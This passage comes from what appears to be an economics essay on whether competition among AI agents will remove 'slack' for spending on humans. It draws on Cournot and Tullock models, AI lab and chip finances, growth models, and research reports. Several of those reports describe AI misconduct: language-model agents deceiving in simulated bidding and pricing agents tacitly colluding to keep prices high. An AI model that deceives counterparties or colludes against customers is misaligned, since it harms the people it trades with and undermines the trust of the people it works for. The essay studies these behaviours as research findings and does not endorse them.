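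Models that lie more don't always win more often. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that in simulated bidding, one group of models won 80 percent of contests when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66 percent when they allowed it. Honesty may therefore be less of a competitive disadvantage than El and Zou's results suggest, though the models in this group also deceived when the instructions didn't mention it.

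Training can also make models deceive less. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one model deceived in 21 percent of cases before training, in 23 to 25 percent after training directed at business goals, and in 17 to 18 percent after training directed at honesty. The differences are small, and the paper treats them as suggestive rather than confirmed. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines reputation penalties that an online marketplace could impose on dishonest agents, which would make honesty less of a disadvantage.

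The main lesson for the zero-slack argument is that competition could remove costly preferences from AIs much faster than from firms. Bank deregulation took effect over decades, and even the unluckiest Austrian start-ups took time to fail, whereas El and Zou changed their models' behaviour with a single pass through about a thousand examples. A company whose AI spends too much on humans could retrain it without waiting for a rival to displace the company.

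### Whether competition can produce care

In the evidence so far, good conduct appears as an expense that competition reduces. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued almost the opposite in a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He said that humans evolved under severe Malthusian competition and are still capable of love, kindness and friendship, which couldn't have evolved if competition destroyed all values.

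Millidge argues that cooperation is a strong competitive strategy, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. Emotions such as anger help the group punish members who take advantage of the others. Over many generations, people turn the habits that hold groups together into ideals such as justice and honour. Millidge therefore disagrees with Alexander about slack. He thinks slack mostly lets creatures drift at random, and that competition produced many of the values Alexander expects it to destroy.

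Millidge lists six conditions under which cooperative values evolve, and considers how AIs might fail to meet them:

- The agents have roughly equal power, so a coalition can restrain any one of them. A sufficiently powerful AI would have no need of partners.
- They can gain from dealing with one another. An AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers may find little to trade.
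- They have to guard against cheating. If AIs could read one another's internal states, cheating might become impossible, and the values that discourage it would lose their purpose.
- They remember past dealings and care about their reputations. AIs could do better than humans here, because they forget less.
- They can communicate well. AIs might share their thoughts directly, though they might also merge, which would leave no separate agents to cooperate.
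- They have limited computing power, so they rely on rules such as "do not steal". With enough computing power, an agent could work out exactly when stealing pays.

Several commenters on the talk accepted that AIs might cooperate but saw no reason why they would include humans. One compared AIs to corporations, which make agreements and protect their reputations, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another pointed out that human cooperation developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. A third said that an agent that acts like a friend only because it benefits, unlike a real friend, will betray its partner as soon as betrayal benefits it more. In the discussion, Millidge largely conceded that cooperation need not include humans.

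This objection seems to rule out using the talk as a direct answer to the zero-slack argument. Millidge explains how competition can favour values that earn back what they cost, but human upkeep by definition does not. His first condition also fails for humans who contribute nothing to production, because they have little power to offer a coalition.

The talk still leaves open an indirect route, because a disposition that evolved for its usefulness among partners can extend to others, as human affection extends to pets. Millidge also suggests making as many AIs as possible friendly to humans, so that they have an incentive to unite against the exceptions. In Mohseni's model, that kind of policing works only while uncaring variants remain below a tipping point. Affection that has no competitive use may last longest when acting on it costs little money. People who love their dogs, for example,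 mostly buy meat from farms that treat animals badly, because kinder farming makes meat more expensive.

### Why small costs may last longer

Price competition eliminates a costly preference only when the cost is more than the owner can sustain. In the child labour example, an owner without debts could bear the smaller cost indefinitely, but the larger one would use up her capital. This may be why only the most prejudiced Austrian start-ups closed noticeably early.

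A small cost is also hard for competitors to exploit. The original owner could cover a gift of 1 a year by running her business 2 or 3 percent more cheaply than her rivals, and Syverson found far larger differences between US plants. The cost of arranging a takeover offers some protection too. A buyer who ended a gift of 1 a year would add 20 to the value of the business, but ending a gift of 0.1 would add only 2. If the purchase cost 3 to arrange, nobody would buy the business just to end the smaller gift.

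AI could weaken both protections. If firms run copies of the same AI, differences in management will no longer hide a small gift, and AI negotiators might arrange the purchase for far less than 3. An AI's owner can also end a small gift without a purchase by retraining the AI. The growth race has no threshold, but a small gift makes little difference there until wealth has grown enormously.

The evidence on discrimination therefore supports a limited version of the second step of the zero-slack argument. Competition reduced costly favouritism over years or decades, and it did the most harm to the firms whose favouritism seems to have cost them the most. None of these studies saw a preference disappear entirely, and Kline and colleagues found that Black applicants were still losing interviews to prejudice at some of the largest US companies. An AI agent that spent a tiny part of its income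 on humans might last as long as those companies have, but one that spent most of its income on them would be closer to the start-ups that closed early.

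## How market power and transaction costs create slack, and what AI does to them

An owner can afford a more expensive preference if rivals can't easily take her customers. Rivals may be unable to enter her market, which gives her market power, the ability to keep her price above marginal cost. Or customers may not look for a better offer because of transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal. AI is likely to change both market power and transaction costs, and not always in the same direction.

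### A markup without a profit

In Cournot competition, which Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838, firms sell an identical product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose the first unit would sell for 100 more than marginal cost, and each further unit, from any firm, lowers the price by 1. Entering the market costs a firm 100, including the normal return on its capital.

If a firm's rivals together produce *R* units, the firm earns *q*(100 − *R* − *q*) from producing *q* units, before subtracting its entry cost. It earns the most when *q* is (100 − *R*)/2. When all *n* firms do this, each produces 100/(*n* + 1) units, charges 100/(*n* + 1) above marginal cost, and earns the square of that number before subtracting its entry cost.

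With nine firms, each produces 10 units, charges 10 above marginal cost and earns 100, which just covers the cost of entry. If a tenth firm entered, each would earn only about 83, so it stays out. The markup can last indefinitely even though economic profit is zero.

The markup therefore gives these owners no more to spend on humans than the normal return they would get under perfect competition. They would have more only if something kept other firms out. If the government licenses only four firms, each produces 20 units, charges 20 above marginal cost, earns 400 and keeps 300 after paying 100 for entry. In an open market where entry cost 400, four firms would charge the same price but keep nothing. We can't infer from the markup or the number of firms whether owners have extra money, so economy-wide markups are a poor measure of slack.

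AI could make entry cheaper or more expensive. If AI programmers and managers cut the cost of entry to 25, nineteen firms would enter and the markup would fall to 5. If every competitor needed a costly AI model of its own, fewer firms would enter and markups would be higher. In both cases economic profit would return to zero unless something blocked entry.

### What a race costs

A barrier to entry can make its owner rich, so firms spend money trying to get one. Gordon Tullock modelled this in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) as a contest for a prize worth *V*, in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A rival that spends *x* while the others spend *Y* can expect to gain *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. That gain is largest when (*x* + *Y*)² = *VY*. If each of *n* equal rivals spends to maximize its expected gain, each spends (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², and their total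 spending is (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*.

When rivals compete for a rent of 100, two spend a total of 50, five spend 80 and ten spend 90. With ten rivals, each spends 9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, so each has an expected gain of only 1, and their combined spending uses up nearly all of the rent.

The winner still has a prize of 100 that cost it only 9. If it used its own money, it can be generous. But if the same investors funded all ten rivals, they have paid 90 for a prize of 100 and will want most of it back. The 90 also stays in the economy. The chip maker may have made a large profit if the rivals spent it on computer chips, and their customers may get better products if they spent it on research.

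### Chip makers and AI laboratories in late 2026

The AI race has been very profitable for NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, which means its products sold for about four times their direct cost.

NVIDIA's operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion. That left an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue. Most of this is probably economic profit, unlike the markup of the nine firms, which only covers a large fixed cost. In the same three months, the company paid out $28.1 billion to shareholders, which it evidently didn't need to stay competitive.

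NVIDIA's margin was slightly higher than a year earlier, even though revenue had doubled. The company expects its margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear contracts for memory. If memory is scarce too, its makers can take some of the rent. The contracts may also protect NVIDIA, since a rival chip designer has to find memory that NVIDIA hasn't already reserved.

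AI developers look more like Tullock's contestants. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 percent from the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

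Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge, which arose because notes convertible into shares became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $693 million. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's share prospectus, puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

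Anthropic is therefore close to breaking even on its operations while its revenue grows very fast. One would expect this of a company that spends nearly everything it earns on trying to win a prize, although many fast-growing companies without such rivals also break even. Anthropic's computing costs were 55 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201 percent a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that share keeps falling, Anthropic could start to keep more of what it earns.

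Much of the money goes to other large companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to paying Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon $110 billion or more, and Microsoft $44.9 billion under cloud computing contracts that run for seven to ten years. Amazon and Google also own large stakes in Anthropic, so they could profit from the race as suppliers and as shareholders.

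A laboratory's lead with any one model disappears quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. At the median rate, a capability that costs $100 today would cost $38 in three months. Some of this decline comes from cheaper production, which doesn't reduce profits, and some from competition.

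Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure on prices. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. Once an open-weight model matches one of those models, anyone with suitable hardware can sell its output, so the price of that level of capability should fall towards the cost of running the open-weight model.

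A laboratory can keep charging high prices only by releasing something better, which means paying to develop it. Loyal customers might give it a longer-lasting advantage. Anthropic reported that customers who had spent $100 the year before were now spending about $900. But in a rapidly growing market, customers might increase their spending that much even if they could easily switch to a competitor.

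The rent from having the best model lasts for months, while the rent from making the best chips has so far lasted for years. Electricity connections and sites for data centres may hold their value even longer where nobody can quickly build more.

### Algorithms that keep prices high

Firms already in a market can also create slack by not undercutting one another. If the nine firms cut their total output from 90 to 50, the price rises to 50 above marginal cost and each firm keeps about 178 after paying its entry cost. Human managers usually have to communicate to arrange this, and in most countries they can be prosecuted for it.

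Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that computer programs can collude without communicating. They had two simple learning programs, neither instructed to cooperate, set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each program tried different prices and gradually came to favour those that had earned the most profit, given what both had charged in the previous round.

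After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the two programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The figure was 64 percent with three programs and 56 percent with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. Undercutting was therefore unprofitable, which kept prices high.

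Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave a similar task to pricing agents built on GPT-4, a language model, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). These agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes in the instructions affected their prices. Agents told not to do anything that undermined profitability charged more than agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales. The written plans of the higher-priced agents often included concerns about price wars.

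*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) also cites evidence from real petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only after all of them had adopted it. A station with no competitors nearby gains nothing from softer competition, so this pattern suggests that the software reduced competition rather than simply setting prices more skilfully.

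It isn't clear that more capable AIs would collude more. Hadfield and Koh describe research by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin which suggests that simple programs settle on high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. When the researchers forced the programs to experiment more, prices moved towards the competitive level. A more capable AI might not make this mistake, but it might also understand better why a price war would hurt it.

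Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated an online marketplace where language-model agents bid for work. When the marketplace published the previous round's winning prices, the agents kept undercutting one another instead of colluding, and prices fell below those in a marketplace with sealed bids. But published prices also help colluding sellers notice when one of them cheats, so publishing prices can either keep them high or lower them, depending on the market.

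Successful collusion creates slack only while outsiders stay out. If new firms could enter the nine-firm market and share in the high price, they would keep entering until the market had 25 firms, each producing 2 units and earning 100 before fixed costs. The price would still be 50 above marginal cost, but economic profit would return to zero.

### The costs of making a deal

Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that buying on a market has costs beyond the price, such as those of finding a supplier and making a contract. A firm does a task itself as long as that is cheaper than paying the price plus these costs.

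Suppose outside translators charge 100 for a job, and finding one, agreeing on terms and checking the work costs another 8. A firm with its own translators has no financial reason to replace them unless they cost more than 108 for the same job, so the transaction costs allow up to 8 of waste or generosity. If AI agents reduce these costs to 2, a firm that wants to save money will buy from outside once its own translators cost more than 102.

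Even tiny transaction costs can have large effects. In *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971), Peter Diamond considered many shops selling the same product to customers who have to pay a little to visit each additional shop. If every shop charges the competitive price, any one of them can charge slightly more without losing the customers who have already walked in, because another visit would cost them more than they would save. The other shops can do the same, so prices rise step by step until they reach the monopoly price.

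If all customers could see every price without having to search, the same shops would have to charge no more than their costs. In later versions of the model, some customers compare all prices and others don't, and the average price falls as the first group grows. AI shopping agents that compare prices for their owners would enlarge the first group.

Real shops fall somewhere in between. Zvi (2019), in *Imperfect Competition*, found identical packages of butter for $3.19, $3.79 and about $4.49 in three New York supermarkets within a few blocks. He thinks customers choose a shop mainly for its location and prefer to buy everything in one trip, so a shop can charge more for items whose prices they don't check. He also says producers at a farmers' market have some freedom to make what they like, so a farmer who likes extra sharp cheddar will make it even if something else would earn more.

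One reader objected that Zvi was treating ordinary inefficiencies as good, when the world had become richer by producing more efficiently. Zvi replied that inefficiency is usually bad for a market but can make some kinds of value possible. Both points seem right to me in the butter example, where buyers pay for whatever freedom the expensive shop has. But high prices alone don't prove that the shopkeeper has any freedom. If anyone can open a shop nearby, new shops will divide up the sales until none earns more than the normal return, as in the nine-firm market.

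Coase's ideas also suggest how lower transaction costs could create slack. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree to stop any activity that costs them more in total than it brings in. The spending in Tullock's contest is one such activity. If the ten rivals could make a binding agreement to stop spending and share the prize equally, each would get 10 instead of an expected 1.

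AI agents might be better than people at making such agreements. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read one another's source code and cooperate only with agents programmed to do the same. In theory, two such agents can cooperate even if they meet only once and each would gain by cheating. The agreement would still attract newcomers who wanted a share, and each agent would have to be sure that the code it read was the code its partner was running.

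### Why markets need some ignorance

Perfect competition requires full information, and AI makes information cheaper. But as long as information costs anything, prices can't reflect all of it, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything traders could learn from research, nobody could recover the cost of doing it. Traders would stop, prices would become less informative, and research would become profitable again.

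In the model, the market settles where traders who pay for information do no better, after costs, than traders who only watch the price. Traders who only watch the price then face *e*^(2*ac*) times as much uncertainty about an asset's payoff, measured by its variance, as traders who bought the information. Here *c* is the cost of the information and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.1, traders without the information face 22 percent more variance. If AI cuts the cost of the information by 90 percent, the gap shrinks to 2 percent.

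The extra trading profits of informed traders only cover the cost of their research, so, like the nine firms' markup, they create no slack. An agent that can learn the same facts at a lower cost than others does come out ahead. If the information brings in 10 and most traders spend 10 to get it, an AI agent that spends 4 keeps 6. But if everyone used the same AI, more traders would buy the information until it brought in only about 4.

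### AI agents as traders

Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, negotiating and writing contracts. They also expect new problems. If sending a job application or a bid takes almost no time or money, recipients may get far too many. Sellers may also make their prices harder for agents to compare, which would bring back some search costs.

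An agent must also know what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search for suitable partners among an unlimited number of other copies. If people differ in enough ways, small errors in the copies add up, and a person would do better by meeting just two candidates in person. In bargaining, an owner gets better terms from an agent that is slow to agree, but if both sides use such agents, they may miss deals that would benefit everyone.

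In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested language models in a simulated market where some models shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when search worked perfectly, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering better quality.

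A tendency like this would give fast sellers some slack, because customers' agents would miss better offers that arrived later. That slack might not last, because rivals would spend money to answer even faster, as in Tullock's contest, and developers could train shopping agents to wait and compare offers.

Workers in an AI labour market may have less slack than sellers. In a simulation by Chiu and colleagues, agents could use each round either to bid for jobs or to train for future ones. Publishing the winning prices made them charge less and train less. The most successful language model won 15 percent of the market, and its winning bids averaged 55 percent of what the customer had offered to pay. Under this competition, a generous agent would presumably have cut its spending on humans before it cut its own training.

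Chiu and colleagues also studied what happens when one agent can do many jobs at once, as copies of an AI could. With a single type of job, the agents with the best reputations took most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same amount and close to 1 when one has nearly everything, was 0.70. With 64 types of job it was 0.24, because agents could build separate reputations in different specialities. These agents acted at random, so the result reflects the rules of the marketplace and doesn't show how clever AIs would behave in it.

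Some barriers to AI agents have little to do with their abilities. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an entrepreneur who has to fill in web forms, pay by credit card and enter a code sent to his phone before he can sell any software. An AI agent may be unable to do these things on its own. But companies can redesign the forms and payment systems, so I don't expect these barriers to protect human sellers for long.

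Other transaction costs could leave humans with less. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than the rest, and buyers can't always tell them from machines that work properly. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Because the problem starts with buyers' inability to tell the machines apart, cheaper inspection could help humans, even though cheaper search would reduce many sellers' slack.

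### Whether an oligopoly can pay for alignment

In *the singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), Millidge claimed that an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, can bear an "alignment tax" that a competitive market cannot. This tax is the money, speed or performance a developer gives up to keep its AI aligned with human interests. Millidge therefore wanted AI to remain concentrated in a few models. He feared that selection among a large and varied population of models would undo any alignment developers had achieved.

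The claim can be tested in the nine-firm market and its variants. Suppose alignment adds 1 to the cost of each unit. The table gives economic profit per firm, so a negative number means the owner earns less than the normal return.

| Market | No firm pays the tax | One firm pays alone (its profit) | All firms pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine firms, anyone can enter for 100 | 0 | −17 | −2 |
| Four firms, anyone can enter for 400 | 0 | −31 | −8 |
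| Four firms, entry cost them 100 and is now closed | 300 | 269 | 292 |

The firm in the closed market can easily afford the tax. The firm in the open four-firm market is also an oligopolist but has no economic profit to pay with. Relative to its entry cost, its loss is smaller than that of one of the nine firms, so concentration helps a little. Either firm could pay out of its normal return if it owned its capital. The barrier to entry therefore matters more than the number of sellers.

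A firm also loses much less when its rivals pay the same tax, because customers then bear most of the cost. In the nine-firm market, the price rises by 0.9 when every firm's cost rises by 1. This supports Millidge's argument in *against ubiquitous alignment taxes* that governments can and should require all developers to pay. He added that some constraints on AI aren't a tax. Training language models to follow instructions limits what they write, but also makes them much more useful to customers.

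His forecast for the industry has held up less well. He expected the AI race to settle quickly into a "cosy and slow oligopoly" with plenty of slack, and cited models that companies had finished but not released. One commenter pointed out that the nuclear arms race took more than half a century to settle down like this. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models in late 2026, but the race between them is not cosy or slow. Anthropic alone has $895 billion of commitments on its books.

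Even so, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, so it can afford some delay. Its investors also have limited power to object. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, which makes it hard for a hostile buyer to take over the company and end its spending on safety.

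But this money comes from investors who expect Anthropic to win something large, and it would be harder to raise if they stopped expecting that. Zvi thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. A company in this position can bear a small safety burden alone but wants its rivals to share a large one, which is roughly consistent with the table.

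In his 2025 talk, Millidge gave a reason why a world with many AIs might not be perfectly competitive. Plankton live in nearly uniform water and compete fiercely, yet they have evolved into many species, because each successful species creates opportunities for others. AI agents might specialize similarly, leaving each with only a few direct rivals. But a specialist keeps extra profits only if others find it hard to enter the same specialty, and copying an AI may be much easier than evolving a new species.

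### Whether AI will shrink or enlarge slack

The case that AI will reduce slack is strongest for ordinary sellers and workers. Many survive because customers don't compare prices, or because replacing them would cost more than it saved. AI agents that search at length and draw up contracts cheaply would remove much of this protection. If sellers can also copy one another's AI, few will have a lasting advantage in skill. The agents that trained less when they could see one another's prices may be an early sign of how such markets would work.

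The case for more slack begins with things that AI makes more valuable but can't quickly multiply. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) models this with tasks that are each worth 1 if completed. An AI working alone succeeds with probability *z*. Turning a messy need into a task that an AI can attempt costs *C*. This is largely a transaction cost, and it covers specifying the job, supplying data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

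If *C* is less than *z*, firms keep creating tasks until they have used all the available computing power, and the owners of that computing power earn *z* − *C* per task. With *z* at 0.8 and *C* at 0.3, the owners earn 0.5. If better AI agents reduced *C* to 0.1, the owners would earn 0.7. Economic profit is zero in both cases, but the lower transaction costs would increase the rent on computing power.

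If *C* is at least as large as *z*, nobody creates new tasks. If there is then more computing power than the existing tasks can use, some of it stands idle and the price of computing power falls to zero. The owners of the existing tasks collect the whole 0.8. In this model, a glut of chips moves the rent to whatever is still scarce rather than eliminating it.

Garicano takes the amount of computing power as given. If chip production could expand freely, high rents would lead people to build more chips until each earned only what it cost to make and run. NVIDIA's margins suggest this hasn't happened yet. Slack could also come from agreements between AIs to avoid costly races, or from collusion in markets that newcomers can't enter, though nobody has seen either on a large scale.

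I think AI will probably increase total slack over the next few years but leave less of it to ordinary sellers. The increase depends heavily on the scarcity of chips and other data-centre inputs, so it could shrink if supply catches up with demand. The loss for ordinary sellers seems more certain, because it requires only that AI agents become somewhat better at comparing offers than the ones Microsoft tested in 2025.

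## How growth preserves slack, and when it stops doing so

Average income rises when output grows faster than the number of people, or AIs, with a claim on it. If output grows by 3 percent a year and the number of claimants by 1 percent, average income doubles in about 35 years. If the number of claimants grows by 4 percent a year, average income halves in about 70. Alexander's rats multiplied faster than the resources they lived on. Most people today live where output is growing faster than the population. Many of them earn more than they need to live and keep working, so they have slack even where markets are fiercely competitive.

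### How slowly population caught up with wages

English history partly fits the Malthusian idea that population growth uses up any gain in income. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) covers wages and population in England from 1250 to 1870. Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels.

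But this took centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that pace, a population that had been stable would need 120 to 230 years to double, even if wages stayed high. So even slow technological improvement could keep ahead of population growth. Productivity grew by only about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800, but in their model a few centuries of modest growth can keep wages several times higher than at other times.

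The historical essay *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) similarly argues that, for farming in general, population growth would outpace any gain in production given infinite time, but history has had only limited time. Farmers had arguably not finished spreading across the Earth when the industrial revolution changed the basis of production.

Robin Hanson thinks the present abundance is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he pointed out that wealth per person has been rising only because income has lately grown faster than population. People in richer countries have fewer children, but groups such as the Hutterites, a religious community with large families, grow much faster than everyone else. He expects such groups to outgrow the economy eventually and bring average income close to subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent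 it. He called our era a dream time because wealth lets people live long and happy lives while acting on false beliefs and on values that don't help them multiply.

Hanson expected people to be basically happy in the poorer world that follows. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he hadn't thought much about how painful the return might be. A reader of the original essay doubted that the return would happen everywhere, because whoever was in charge would restrict reproduction where it caused them problems. Hanson's argument also requires the children of large families to keep having large families, and many of them leave the group or change their minds, whereas a copied AI starts with exactly the goals of its original.

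### Workers that can be copied

Raising a human worker takes about two decades, but an AI worker is ready as soon as somebody loads it onto an idle chip. Copying AI workers can therefore push wages down to the cost of running them much faster than population growth could.

Suppose *N* workers on a fixed area of land produce 100√*N* a year. With 100 workers, output is 1,000. One more worker would add about 5, so in a competitive market each worker earns 5 and the landowner collects the remaining 500 as rent. If a worker costs 1 a year to keep running, each has 4 to spare. Suppose anyone can then copy the workers. Copying is profitable until another worker adds only 1 to output, which happens at 2,500 workers.

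| | Workers | Output | Pay per worker | All workers' pay after running costs | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 400 | 500 |
| After copying | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 2,500 |
| After copying, with productivity doubled | 10,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 10,000 |

The zero-slack argument is right that copying removes the workers' slack in this economy, but it is wrong about the landowner. Total slack rises from 900 to 2,500 because the land has become more valuable. When better technology doubles what any number of workers can produce, the copies multiply again and the landowner receives the whole gain. A human who does the same job as the copies also earns 1 a year, which may not be enough to live on.

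The scarce input today is chips rather than land. If chips became plentiful, most of the rent would probably go to the owners of energy and land.

### Wages when AI can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they need. Machines take over the simplest tasks first. People can do any task, and machines can do the automated ones just as well. Every task contributes to output, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

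Let *K* be the amount of work that machines can do and *L* the amount that people can do. In the simplest version of the model, people remain scarce while the automated share of tasks is below *K*/(*K* + *L*). Above that share, there are more people than the remaining tasks need, so some people have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. The table applies the model's formula to one unit of labour and invented amounts of capital. It sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can make up for another, at 0.5.

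| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80 percent |
| 80 percent | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 percent |
| 80 percent | 9 | 9 | 3.2 | 36 percent |
| 100 percent | 9 | 10 | 1 | 10 percent |

With capital of 4, automating half of the tasks raises wages, but automating 80 percent brings them back to where they started. If capital has grown to 9 by then, people are still scarce at 80 percent and their wages are higher than ever. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Workers lose the race once automation is complete, because people are then no longer scarce, however much capital there is.

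In their simulations, wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too complex to automate. Korinek's later summary, in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), describes two cases in which AI learns to do everything, one taking 20 years and the other 5. In the 20-year case, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges.

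Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models long-run wages, assuming that AI can do any work with enough computing power and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace her. On average this is more than people earned before such AI existed, but it stops rising with the economy.

Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. All human brains combined perform roughly 10²⁸, so in that economy people would earn about one part in 10²⁶ of total income. They could still live better than they do now, provided their wages bought as much food and housing as the model implies.

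The economics writer Noah Smith (2024) is more optimistic in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything, but argues that people will still have work because AI will be used for something more valuable. In his example, an hour of a human doctor's time produces $200 worth of care. A certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 worth of care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Replacing the doctor would take a fifth of that computing power, which could have produced $400 worth of engineering, so she keeps her job.

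How much she can charge depends on what the computing power could earn elsewhere. If its best alternative use earned only $500, replacing her would cost $100, and she couldn't charge more than that. Smith expects the value of computing power to keep rising, because a richer society will always find new uses for AI. In Restrepo's model, that value levels off, because AI can expand every kind of work that growth depends on, so none of it keeps gaining value. Smith shows why people might keep their jobs, but not that their wages would keep rising once AI can do everything.

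### When food becomes too expensive

Smith grants an important exception for energy, which both people and AI need. People don't need computer chips to live, so AI can use all the chips in the world without depriving anyone of food. But if more energy were all it took to make more computing power, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. He compares this to the fate of horses when motor vehicles arrived. Horses could still pull things, but the city land and human effort that went into keeping them had become more valuable for other uses.

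Higher wages protect people only up to a point. Suppose a person earns 100 and spends 10 of it on food. If her income rises tenfold, to 1,000, she can keep buying the same food until its price has risen a hundredfold, at which point it takes her whole income. With the same raise, someone who started out spending half of her income on food would reach that limit after a twentyfold price rise.

A hundredfold increase in food prices would require a very high demand for land or energy. Suppose a field produces food worth 500 a year, and a data centre operator offers the farmer 50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. If we ignore the farmer's other costs, the food would have to become a hundred times as expensive for farming to earn as much as the lease. Food prices would rise that much only if operators made such offers for a large part of the world's farmland.

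Wages in Restrepo's model would not keep up with land and energy prices indefinitely, because they stay constant while demand for land and energy grows. His model leaves out land and includes energy only as part of a computing supply that grows without limit. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce input such as minerals to their own model, growth eventually stops and wages collapse. Landowners would gain from the same rise in prices, so the danger is greatest for people who live on wages or a fixed allowance.

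A comment on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* takes the exception further, arguing that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, it would be more profitable to use the resources that keep people alive to run more AIs. People's comparative advantage would then exist only in theory.

Smith doubts that it would go that far. Computer chips are very difficult to make, and the cost of a chip factory has risen much faster than the price of energy, so something other than energy seems to limit the supply of chips. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. But he knows that markets have left local people without enough food before. In late nineteenth-century India, growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he emphasised this danger more and called for legal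 limits on the land and energy that data centres use.

### Whether growth makes humans cheap to keep

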